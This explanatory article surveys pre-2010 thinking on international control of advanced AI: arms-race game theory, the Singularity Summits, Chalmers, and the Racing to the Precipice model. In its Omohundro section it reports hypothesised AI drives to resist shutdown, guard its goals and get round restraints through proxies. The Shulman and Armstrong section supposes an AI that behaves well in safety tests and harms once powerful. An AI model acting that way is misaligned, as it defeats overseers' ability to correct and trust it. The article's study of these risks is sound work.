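# International governance of advanced AI: what was proposed before 2010

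## Who was discussing international control of advanced AI before 2010?

International governance of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means the treaties, agencies and shared rules that states might use to jointly steer, slow or ban the development of machines at least as capable as people. Before 2010 the subject had no name and was not a profession. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, his history of the Oxford institute where he worked, Sandberg (2024) dates the start of AI governance as a field with its own research agenda to 2017. Earlier writers discussed regulation, arms control, or "relinquishment", the computer scientist Bill Joy's proposal to give up research into technologies that seem too dangerous. They were philosophers, policy scholars, AI researchers and a few arms-control specialists, and several of them treated AI as one worry among many.

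### What AI could do in 2005–2009

The AI of those years consisted of separate programs, each able to do only one job. In October 2005, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert race organised by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In the first such race, nineteen months earlier, no vehicle had got as far as eight miles. In December 2006, the chess program Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by four points to two. Programs were still far behind human professionals at the board game Go. MoGo beat a professional in August 2008, but with a head start of nine stones.

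In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's scientific society, convened a panel of leading researchers to consider the social effects of their work. The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that members wanted research on machines that could better explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, and on smoother transitions between automated reasoning and human control. The members also discussed computer viruses that might one day learn about their victims and act in secret, though the chairs knew of no one who had yet used AI this way.

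AI scientists, according to Horvitz and Selman, openly called progress in their field "somewhat disappointing in its pace". They were judging it against hopes and expectations that had built up over the years, and almost any steady advance would have looked slow by comparison. The two chairs also reported that companies and other organisations were putting AI into real use at a growing rate, sometimes on a large scale, and that toolkits were bringing advanced methods to developers outside the research community. So the disappointment was probably more about how far AI remained from anything like general human ability than about a lack of useful products.

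Sandberg likewise recalls that most mainstream thinkers did not see AI as moving fast, and that his institute was somewhat unusual in thinking AI could transform the world in the not-too-distant future. He wrote this in 2024, as an insider and with hindsight. His recollection is easier to trust because the AAAI chairs, who wrote at the time and did not share the institute's outlook, describe the same mood.

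### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Two ideas led people to discuss controlling advanced AI before it existed. The first is superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2003 as an intellect that "vastly outperforms the best human brains" in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The definition covers only performance, so it leaves open whether the intellect is conscious, what goals it has and how it would be built. The chess program Deep Fritz does not qualify because it outperforms people at only one activity.

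The second idea, the intelligence explosion, comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. If a machine surpasses every human at every intellectual activity, it can also design better machines than people can. Those machines can design better ones again, so ability may rise very quickly once the process has begun. Good welcomed this prospect. The abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The people who later thought about control adopted his mechanism but drew a much more worried conclusion from it.

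Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) added a second part to the argument in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*. They pointed out that people can copy software freely as long as there is hardware to run it, so one superintelligent program could soon become billions. If many of the copies did AI research, the research community would grow by orders of magnitude, and each advance would make its members more intelligent. They argued that safety might therefore become urgent quite suddenly, and that safety research would have to be done before anyone could tell when it would be needed. The same reasoning applies to treaties, which take years to negotiate. Governments that waited for clear evidence of danger might have no time left to agree on anything.

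Good's premises show only that a sufficiently able machine could design a better one, not how much better or how soon. An explosion would require that the gains not shrink from one generation to the next, and that the work not have to wait for slow steps such as building chip factories or running physical experiments. Shulman and colleagues were careful to write only of a "potential" rapid succession of machines.

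Shulman and colleagues also did not claim that superintelligence was likely. Their case rested on expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do, so a very large harm can outweigh a small probability. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, argued similarly that even a slight chance of so great a catastrophe demands attention. But nobody had a good estimate of the probability, and this reasoning gives weight to any scenario that is terrible enough. It is a decent reason for study, which is all that Shulman and colleagues asked for. Hughes wanted worldwide regulation with powers of enforcement, and the argument seems to me too weak to justify that on its own.

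### Coordination problems

A dangerous technology becomes an international matter when no country can deal with it alone. The usual reason is a coordination problem, in which each party, acting in its own interest, helps bring about a result that all of them like less than one they could reach together. In a crowded restaurant, for example, the guests at each table speak up to hear each other over the rest, until everyone is shouting and nobody hears any better than at the start. Guests who lower their voices on their own can no longer hear each other. All would be better off if everyone spoke softly, but even then each table would gain by being slightly louder than the others.

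States can end up in the same position as the tables in the restaurant. A government may want to slow its AI work for the sake of safety but fear that a rival will not, so neither slows down. This kind of competition to build advanced AI first is an AI arms race. It is worse than the restaurant because a state can hide a research programme, while diners can hear who is shouting. An intelligence explosion also might leave no second attempt, unlike a noisy room, which can become quiet again.

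### The groups

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, with money from the author James Martin. It had three salaried researchers besides its director. Its first major project, with European Union funding, dealt with the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg writes that the risk from AI worried members a good deal but was not yet a core part of their academic research. That began to change in 2009, when Bostrom started a book on threats to human survival and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest.

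In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (since 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) to speed progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that giving such a machine human values would be a serious problem, and the institute turned to that. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the institute's purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The institute tried to do this mainly through the design of the AI itself. By its own account, it did not draft an international agreement on superintelligence until 2025.

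Bostrom also co-founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank, with Hughes in 2004, according to the nonprofit directory Idealist. Its members call their outlook "technoprogressive," meaning that they expect technology to improve human life, provided it is safe and its benefits are shared fairly. Hughes, a public-policy scholar at Trinity College in Hartford, Connecticut, wrote one of the period's fullest proposals for international regulation.

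These three groups overlapped. Yudkowsky spoke at the Oxford institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks and wrote a chapter for the book of the same name, which Bostrom co-edited. LessWrong, the online forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writings, developed from a group blog that the Oxford institute started in 2006. Because of these ties, agreement among the groups' members is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected people would be.

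The AAAI panel was not part of this circle and doubted its central forecast. The same was mostly true of the scholars of nanotechnology regulation, who studied how states might oversee molecular-scale engineering. For example, Gary Marchant and Douglas Sylvester published a 2006 paper on transnational models for such regulation, and Hughes drew on it.

The critics of military robots were the last group to come together. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, Peter Asaro, a philosopher, and Robert Sparrow, a bioethicist, had read each other's papers. In September 2009 they met in Sheffield, one of them by electronic link, and founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). Their founding statement did not address superintelligence. Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) recall in *Armed military robots* that the group was troubled because US military planning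 documents had, since the early 2000s, included autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision for each attack.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Joy calls for relinquishment in *Wired* magazine (April); the Singularity Institute begins work |
| 2003 | Bostrom publishes his definition of superintelligence; the astronomer Martin Rees publishes *Our Final Hour*, on threats to humanity in this century |
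| 2004 | Bostrom and Hughes found the IEET; the US judge Richard Posner publishes *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* |
| 2005 | The Future of Humanity Institute opens; the inventor Ray Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near*, a hopeful account of accelerating technology |
| 2006 | Marchant and Sylvester publish their paper on nanotechnology regulation |
| 2007 | Hughes proposes a global system of technology regulation (August) |
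| 2008 | The Future of Humanity Institute holds its conference on global catastrophic risks; the AAAI convenes its panel |
| 2009 | The AAAI panel meets at Asilomar, California (February), and its chairs report (August); four scholars found ICRAC (September); Shulman and colleagues present their paper in Tokyo (October) |

### One danger among several

Outside the Singularity Institute and the robotics debate, writers seldom treated AI by itself. Joy had set the pattern in 2000 by grouping it with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, because he thought the products of all three might copy themselves. Unlike a gun, an engineered virus, a molecular machine or a robot that builds robots could spread without further human help. The IEET similarly expected nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science to converge.

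Within this grouping, AI usually came last. Hughes began with engineered germs, for which he could cite the Soviet weapons programme, then turned to molecular machines, which were several decades away by the estimates he cited, and "finally, and most speculatively" to robots. He also saw the danger differently from Good. He wrote that computing power was doubling every eighteen months and that desktop computers would match the complexity of the human brain within a decade or so. If minds arise from complexity alone, he argued, a self-willed intelligence might emerge on the internet without anyone designing it. The argument depends on that premise, for which he gave no evidence, and the powerful AI systems of later years came from companies that set out to build them.

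The grouping also gave people who thought about AI some precedents, because biotechnology and nanotechnology already fell under some international rules, though weak ones. The Biological Weapons Convention had been in force since 1975 but had no inspectors. The Codex Alimentarius, a joint body of two United Nations agencies, issued voluntary safety guidelines for trade in genetically modified food, and a World Trade Organization agreement covered trade in nanomaterials that might be toxic.

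Nothing comparable existed for AI. Hughes found that computing systems with the potential for "self-willed intelligence" faced no international regulation except intellectual property protection. US export controls did require a licence to sell some systems of military importance abroad, such as encryption software. Two UN Security Council resolutions obliged every state to keep the means of making weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups, but they would apply to AI only where someone could use it to produce weapons.

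Hughes was arguing for new institutions, so he had good reason to stress their absence. But ICRAC's founders give the same account of armed robots. Altmann and colleagues write that in 2009 states had held no international discussion of the ethical and humanitarian questions these weapons would raise. *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* (Sharkey, 2014) reports that the first multilateral meeting on autonomous weapons took place in Geneva in May 2014, with 87 countries present. Before 2010, then, people discussed international control in books, at conferences and in a few university lecture rooms, and no government took part.

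## What did university lectures say about governing advanced AI?

University lecturers before 2010 said a good deal about whether machines would overtake people, but very little about what governments should do if that happened. Most of those who worried about the danger left it to engineers to give the machines the right goals. A few mentioned treaties, bans or a world government, usually in a sentence or two. Some of the relevant talks took place outside universities, at hobby groups and futurist conferences, but the speakers were largely the same people.

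Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity" for the moment when machines surpass human intelligence. In his slides for a futurist conference, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he named a military arms race as one route to a "hard takeoff", a very sudden rise in machine ability. He also thought there were very good arguments that research bans are futile. The two points are connected, because a state in an arms race has the strongest motive to break a ban.

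### The Stanford summit of May 2006

On 13 May 2006 Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program hosted the first Singularity Summit, a free public event. The organisers' press release, which Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded to a mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, listed a question for each of nine speakers. None of the questions concerned states or treaties. Bostrom's came closest, but it was about whether superintelligence would help to reduce other dangers, such as the use of nanotechnology in war. Kurzweil's publicist, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*, wrote that more than 1,800 people filled the hall and another 1,000 were on the waiting list. The publicist may have rounded these figures up, but the audience was large for the subject.

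Three days before the first Singularity Summit, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, complained in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (Hibbard, 2006) that no speaker was likely to argue for regulating intelligent machines. He suggested that treaties like those on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons could cover intelligent weapons, and thought regulation would work only if a broad public movement supported it, as one had supported consumer safety. He also asked why the organisers had not invited Hughes. They invited him the next year, and in *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes, 2007) he told the second summit, in San Francisco, that people would need to take several steps to keep machine minds from threatening everyone else.

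Hibbard had some hope of Bostrom, who had already written about regulating nanotechnology and biotechnology. IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007) would have disappointed him. Bostrom spoke about existential risks, which would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He listed badly programmed superintelligence among the possible causes of sudden extinction. He discussed government mainly as another danger. A "misguided world government" might stop technological progress for good, and a totalitarian regime might hold a later civilisation to a fraction of its potential. Bostrom thought world government quite possible in the long run, because people had already gone from tribes to cities, nation states and regional bodies. But he told the audience that including it on his list was not an argument for or against international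 governance. He did not use the word "singleton", his own term for a world order with a single top decision-maker.

Bostrom said that "we don't really know" what to do, and that a measure which looks helpful can increase the risk. He recommended more research and a community of scholars and policy makers who would take such risks seriously. His examples were networks to watch for epidemics, surveys to track asteroids, work on the safety of nanotechnology, and "Friendly AI" research, the Singularity Institute's name for its attempt to give machines benevolent goals. His only example for AI was therefore a research topic, whereas countries can jointly run epidemic networks and asteroid surveys. This was reasonable in 2006, when nobody could have specified what inspectors of superintelligence should check.

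The environmental writer Bill McKibben was the speaker most likely to ask for a ban. Hibbard described him as wanting to prohibit the radical new technologies completely, and thought no one could persuade every government to agree. The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* gives the title of McKibben's talk as "Being good enough". Little of it seems to survive in writing beyond a few lines by a live-blogger, which Fight Aging! reprints. According to these, McKibben objected to people who hope to live for ever, and said that people were less happy than they had been fifty years earlier. The blogger called his main point a "remarkably shallow platitude". The lines contain no proposal about nations, but the blogger was hostile and may have left one out. Another blogger complained that the loudest applause went to the speakers with the "most reactionary views",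 so the audience may have had more sympathy for restraint than the speakers did as a group.

### Omohundro on machines that improve themselves

Steve Omohundro, a physicist by training who worked on AI at Self-Aware Systems, spoke at Stanford's computer systems colloquium on 24 October 2007. His *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) began with how badly people write software. He said an average programmer on a large project produced about nine working lines a day, and that a number conversion error had destroyed a $500 million rocket. He wanted machines to write programs instead, including their own.

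He then explained why this could be dangerous. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to improve itself, because that makes all its later actions more effective. It also has a reason to protect its goal from change, since a future version with a different goal would no longer work towards the present one. It will resist being switched off, because it can achieve nothing once it is off, and it will try to acquire money, energy and matter, which are useful for nearly every purpose. Omohundro called these last two tendencies "drives". The abstract of his paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) extends the term to self-improvement and describes the drives as present "unless explicitly counteracted". His remedy was "artificial wisdom", meaning building in compassion and respect for human rights and property from the beginning.

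Omohundro proposed nothing about nations or institutions in the Stanford lecture, but his argument raises a problem that good design alone cannot solve. He knew of at least five groups working on self-improving systems, each with its own ideas, and careful design by four of them would not protect anyone from the fifth. He also expected a capable machine to get around restraints, for instance by hiring outsiders or building a proxy with the improved design. If he was right, rules would have to bind every builder before the machine was finished.

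Omohundro came closer to politics on 22 February 2009, in a talk to the Bay Area Artificial Intelligence Group, which was not a university audience. *Creating a Cooperative Future* (Omohundro, 2009) asked whether new technologies would lead to more conflict or more cooperation in a world of humans, AIs and hybrids. Part of his answer was a theory of war between superintelligences. Each would make its own structure so complicated that the other had to waste resources on sensing and predicting it. This works because some problems are much easier to set than to solve, an idea he based on the widely believed but unproven conjecture that P does not equal NP (that computers cannot always quickly find answers they can quickly check). This "Mutually Assured Distraction" would use up so many resources that both sides would have a motive to make peace. A weaker party might survive next to a stronger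 one, since puzzles take few resources to produce.

The rest of the talk was about the terms of that peace. Omohundro wanted "social contracts" that the participants would enforce themselves and that would withstand malice, accidents, collusion and deception. The participants would monitor one another, cap the power any one of them could hold, and punish those who failed to punish offenders. They could reveal their source code and goals so that others could check their promises. Some monitoring would be "provably limited", meaning that an observer could learn only what the contract specified.

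Much of this resembles arms control. Omohundro cited nuclear détente as an example of how groups cooperate, alongside immune systems and the police, but he proposed no treaty or agency for states. His account also has an internal tension, because secrecy protects each party during the conflict, while the contract relies on parties being able to read each other's code. The first party to open its code would lose its protection before knowing whether the rest would follow. The parties therefore have an incentive to want peace but not yet a way to reach it. Omohundro recognized the related difficulty that people would need AIs to design such a system but would first have to be able to trust those AIs.

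Speaking to the World Transhumanist Association in March 2008, he had taken the US Constitution as his model, with its list of rights and separation of powers. That model covers order within one political community but leaves out the harder case of several governments with no common authority over them.

### Two audiences in 2008

In the same talk, Omohundro described AGI-08, a conference in Memphis of about 130 scientists who wanted to build general-purpose AI. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher then working in China, asked them whether work should go "full speed ahead" even if it turned out to have a high likelihood of causing human extinction. By Omohundro's estimate, about half raised their hands, which shocked him. The question was hypothetical, and some people may have raised their hands as a provocation. Still, the response gave governments little reason to rely on researchers to hold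 back voluntarily.

In *The Artilect War* (2005), de Garis predicted that a dispute over whether to build godlike machines, which he called artilects, would end in a war that killed billions. It would be fought between "Cosmists", who want to build the machines, and "Terrans", who want to stop them. He also predicted a global state by about 2050, and explained why in the essay *Globa* (2011). He argued that as internet speeds kept rising, people everywhere would share the same media and eventually a common language, and their countries would merge into blocs and then into one state. This was mainly a forecast about communications and culture, and it doesn't imply any rule or agency for AI. A global state would end rivalry between countries, which is one cause of an AI arms race. It would do much less to prevent the war de Garis feared, because Cosmists and Terrans would live in the same state.

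The Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, from 17 to 20 July 2008, drew scholars from many fields. Yudkowsky spoke about the biases that distort people's judgement of risk, not about treaties. The conference book came out that same summer, but it is not a record of the talks because its chapters were finished beforehand. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the organisers' informal poll, which asked participants how likely various disasters were before 2100. The median answer for human extinction was 19 per cent from all causes and 5 per cent from superintelligent AI. People who attend a conference on catastrophe probably expect one more than others do. These participants were academics who thought the danger real, but the poll did not ask them what governments should do about it.

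### Chalmers: would people choose to stop?

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, gave a talk titled "Simulation and the singularity" at the fourth Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009. He later discussed the subject at West Point, Oxford and several other universities, and published the result as *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). The paper examines whether people might decide against an intelligence explosion more carefully than any other work that grew out of these lectures.

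Chalmers restates Good's argument in three steps. First, human-level AI will exist within centuries. Second, machines more intelligent than any human will follow within decades. Third, superintelligence will follow within further decades, which he defines as intelligence that exceeds the best human mind by at least as much as that mind exceeds a mouse's. He qualifies each step with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings.

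Some defeaters are situational, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources. The others are motivational. People may lose the wish to build such machines as the prospect gets closer, or some people may use legal, financial or military means to prevent others from building them. The machines could also decline to build successors, because they were designed to decline or because they judged that successors would be against their interests.

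Chalmers concludes that the main obstacles to a singularity are likely to be ones of motivation rather than capacity. He also doubts that active prevention could succeed indefinitely, which limits the hope his conclusion offers to anyone who wants governments to act. The two judgements are compatible, because motivation could be the main obstacle and still not last.

Because he allows centuries, a treaty that delayed human-level AI by thirty years would not contradict his conclusion. Diplomats would still consider it a great success, especially if researchers used the time to make the machines safer. His doubts about permanent prevention are therefore weak grounds for dismissing a temporary agreement.

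The paper's most political passage is a footnote about a discussion at West Point, the US Army's academy. Chalmers asked cadets and staff whether the US government might try to prevent such machines from being built because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, since prevention at home would only make a foreign power more likely to build them first. Chalmers adds that one might expect an AI arms race once governments understood what was at stake. A discussion at a military academy does not establish what the US government would have done. The reasoning is plausible, but it applies to a country that stops alone. The government might decide differently if its rivals agreed to stop too and it could check that they had.

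### The surviving record

It is uncertain how much of this Chalmers said in New York. Zimmer (2010), in *Can You Live Forever?*, instead reports his remarks on whether a brain copied into a computer would be conscious and still be the same person. A volunteer transcribed the talk a few years later, but the published paper remains the source for the argument about defeaters, and it also reflects what he heard at the universities he visited after the talk.

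Other talks survive only in part. At Stanford, Omohundro asked the audience to hold the more controversial questions until the end, but the transcript on his website stops before any closing discussion, which is where any student's question about governments would have come up. His 2009 talk on cooperation is known from an abstract and slides, many of which contain only a few words. The 2006 summit was once better documented. Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?* (2006), by an attendee, refers readers to audio of every talk.

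The four summits between 2006 and 2009 had more than eighty talks and panels, and none of their titles mentions a government, a treaty or regulation. Titles are only a rough guide to content, however. Hughes's 2007 talk included a practical proposal that its title did not reveal.

The surviving lectures also heavily overrepresent the Singularity Institute's circle, because the institute filmed its events and had volunteers to transcribe them, while nobody was recording ordinary seminars in law or international relations. Some academic audiences did hear about policy. In 2009 Carl Shulman gave a conference paper on arms control and intelligence explosions, the AAAI panel reported to a session at a large AI conference, and the political scientist P. W. Singer was touring, giving talks on military robots. The surviving lectures cannot show how many others there were, or whether anyone in government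 was listening.

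## Why would each country's own law not be enough?

A country can enforce its laws only on people within its reach. The cadets and staff whom Chalmers met at West Point thought a ban at home would give the lead to a foreign power, an argument that predates their discussion. Some writers concluded from it that nobody could hold the technology back, while others concluded that the competing countries would have to agree on limits.

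### Vinge's argument against bans

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) argued that a law against an advance in automation only ensures that somebody else gets it first, because the economic, military and even artistic advantage of every such advance is so strong. He expected progress to continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it".

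Vinge thought competition would defeat safe design as well. Rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less able than an unrestricted one, so competitors would favour the dangerous kind. Most lecturers of the next decade relied on engineers to make such machines safe. If Vinge was right, the engineers could produce a safe design and others could still pass it over.

Vinge's argument works better against one country's law than against a law that all countries share, because the "somebody else" has to be where the law does not apply. He imagined every government being afraid at once, but his only explanation for why they would fail to act together was people's natural competitiveness. Frightened governments might distrust each other. The outcome would then depend on how much each would lose by coming second and whether it could see what the others were doing, neither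 of which Vinge examined.

History gives Vinge's pessimism some support. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, quotes the arms-control scholar Ted Greenwood, who found in 1986 that no agreement had stopped a technical advance that the United States wanted and was able to make. This could mean that treaties are weak, or just that governments agree to give up only what they do not want. Tomasik also quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who wrote in 2010 that a global agreement on AI-driven weapons would face the same insurmountable obstacles as nuclear disarmament. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, still makes much the same argument as Vinge. He rejects both a pause and an AI safety treaty with China because they would need every country to comply and nobody could reliably check whether they did.

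### Shulman and Armstrong on the nuclear comparison

Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute addressed whether the nuclear record is a good guide to AI in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), a paper for a European conference on computing and philosophy that July. According to the abstract, several authors wanted regulation to slow AI down and leave more time to make it safe. Believers in a coming singularity replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such rules, and some of them cited the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. Shulman promised to discuss how software as capable as people differs from nuclear weapons, but the abstract does not state whether the differences make AI easier or harder to control.

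Shulman and Armstrong concluded in an extended abstract posted in April 2011 that states would gain more from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to coordinate. They began with Chalmers's suggestion that people might choose to hold back from developing AI. A race works against that choice, because a state that hopes for overwhelming military advantage has a reason to pursue even very dangerous research.

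Shulman and Armstrong thought the leader's advantage would come from the speed at which an intelligence explosion might produce new technology of every kind, rather than from armed drones, which a state with slightly older weapons can still deter. If an explosion made research a hundred times faster, for example, a rival six months behind would fall fifty years behind in technology before its own explosion began. Shulman and Armstrong doubted that any single generation of weapons would be decisive against the one before it, but thought a gap of many generations was much more likely to let the leader safely disarm even rivals with nuclear weapons.

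The history of the atomic bomb was used to judge whether a lead of months or years was realistic. The first five nuclear powers were the United States, which held its first test in 1945, the Soviet Union (1949), Britain (1952), France (1960) and China (1964). The shortest gap between these tests was three years, even though Soviet spies had penetrated the American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, and Britain had formally taken part in it.

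Five dates for one technology are weak evidence, and a thief can copy a program without the rare materials needed to build a bomb. The same history also raises doubt about whether a leading country would disarm its rivals, because the United States did not disarm the Soviet Union during its four-year nuclear monopoly. Shulman and Armstrong replied that an intelligence explosion would let a country keep its monopoly with far less money and far fewer deaths.

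### Accidents during development

Shulman and Armstrong saw another difference in the danger of the research itself. Manhattan Project scientists had wondered whether a test might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. Their informal calculations suggested this was extremely unlikely, and a more formal analysis came only after the tests. Because the risk seemed so small, we can learn little from the episode about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a real chance of catastrophe.

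They thought the chance was not negligible with AI. A machine might behave well during safety tests, while it was weak, and cause great harm once it had improved itself and gained power. Such an accident would threaten all of humanity, but the benefits of finishing first would go mainly to the winner. So a state deciding how fast to go would weigh all the benefits of winning but only its own share of the harm.

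They gave examples of how safety might be traded for speed. More computing power lets AI systems run faster or in more copies, which speeds up research but leaves people unable to supervise it in detail. Systems that make decisions at that pace also need very general decision rules, which are harder for people to predict and constrain.

According to Shulman and Armstrong, the states most willing to make such trades would tend to lead, and these would be the states most optimistic about the risk. If ten governments honestly estimate the danger, the one with the lowest estimate has the most reason to hurry, and the lowest of ten estimates is probably too low.

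The case for slowing the race assumes that more time would reduce the risks. Shulman and Armstrong thought it very probable that a careful, centralised effort with plenty of time could avoid them. If they were wrong, slowing the race would delay an accident without making it less likely.

### A worked example

A game with invented numbers shows how two sensible governments could end up racing. Each chooses careful or fast development. A fast government always beats a careful one, and two that make the same choice are equally likely to win. Only the winner's machine can cause a disaster, with a 5 per cent chance if it was developed carefully and 25 per cent if it was developed fast. Winning is worth 100, losing 20 and a disaster 0.

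If both states are careful, each has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding disaster and an average payoff of 60 if it is avoided, so each can expect 57. If both are fast, the chance of avoiding disaster is 75 per cent, and each can expect 45. If only one is fast, the chance is also 75 per cent, but the fast state can expect 75 per cent of 100, or 75, and the careful one 75 per cent of 20, or 15.

| A state's own choice | Losing worth 20, rival careful | Losing worth 20, rival fast | Losing worth 80, rival careful | Losing worth 80, rival fast |
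|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 57 | 15 | 85.5 | 60 |
| Fast | 75 | 45 | 75 | 67.5 |

When losing is worth 20, a state does better by going fast whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 45 each, although each would get 57 if both took care. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A national law that required care would cut that country's result from 45 to 15. It would not reduce the risk to the world, because the fast rival would win and its machine would still carry a 25 per cent chance of disaster.

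Now suppose that losing is worth 80, perhaps because the winner can be trusted to share the benefits. If its rival is careful, a state gets 85.5 by being careful too and 75 by racing, so mutual care is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because a state that is careful alone gets 60 instead of 67.5. Each government needs assurance that the other will be careful, but once it has that assurance, it has no motive to cheat. A national law could provide that assurance if the rival sees the law and expects it to last.

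With these numbers, mutual care becomes stable once losing is worth about 58. Fear of disaster can also make it stable. Even if losing is worth only 20, a country gains nothing by breaking away from mutual care when fast development has more than a 43 per cent chance of disaster. But governments would have to believe the risk was that high, and the most optimistic might not.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

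The game leaves out skill, since a fast state always wins. Shulman and Armstrong had promised a fuller model, and they published one with Bostrom in October 2013. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013) models n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

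Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The solution sought is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The expected loss is the extra risk ε multiplied by the 1/n chance that the team would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en).

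| What teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), or 0 once µ reaches en |
| Only their own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] while µ is below en − e + 1; above that, (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e, where Δ is the best team's lead over the second | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] while µ is below e; above that, add (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

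The last row describes a leader who cuts just enough corners to stay ahead. When its safety level is Δ/e, the second team would have to take so much extra risk to overtake that it does no better than by letting the leader win. Setting µ = 2 in the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
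| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and so does a higher µ, which makes skill matter more than risk-taking. When µ is close to zero, the teams take no precautions at all. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability. With enmity e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk is 4.7 per cent for two teams and 4.0 per cent for five. This is because only weak teams take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

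Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. Whether knowing everyone's capability is riskier than knowing only one's own depends on the other conditions. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 1, for example, the risk is 42 per cent if the teams know everyone's capability and 56 per cent if each knows only its own.

Taken literally, this counts against the openness that arms control needs, but the teams in the model cannot make agreements and can use information only to decide how much to skimp on safety. Armstrong and colleagues recognised that secrecy can hinder trust, and they recommended joint projects, shared discoveries and agreements as ways out of the race. The model also leaves out the exchange of research. Bostrom later argued that rival teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. Tomasik answered that they would not share what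 they learned about building it either, so rivalry might slow the work as well as make it less safe.

Armstrong and colleagues did not consider a team that commits itself to safety, as a country does when it passes a strict safety law, but under their assumptions the result is more hopeful than in the small game. Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 that know nobody's capability. If both are free to race, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If a law holds one team to complete safety and the other knows it, the free team can win most of the time without giving up much safety. Its best safety level rises to about 0.82, and the chance of disaster falls to about 12 per cent. The team under the law also does better, as its expected value rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

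With three teams, however, the same law lowers the risk only from 67 to about 50 per cent, because the two teams it does not bind still race each other. The benefit also depends on rivals believing in the law, and a government can repeal it or run a secret programme. A national law can therefore help but is not enough, and Vinge's claim that it merely lets somebody else win is too strong.

### Would the lead be decisive?

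States race harder when they expect to gain more by finishing first. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) gives a reason to expect a smaller gain. It distinguishes intelligence from "techne", the ability to solve problems with the help of tools and technology. Techne varies more between people than intelligence does, so machines would probably overtake humanity over a prolonged period rather than in one burst. A rival six months behind the leader might then stay roughly that far behind.

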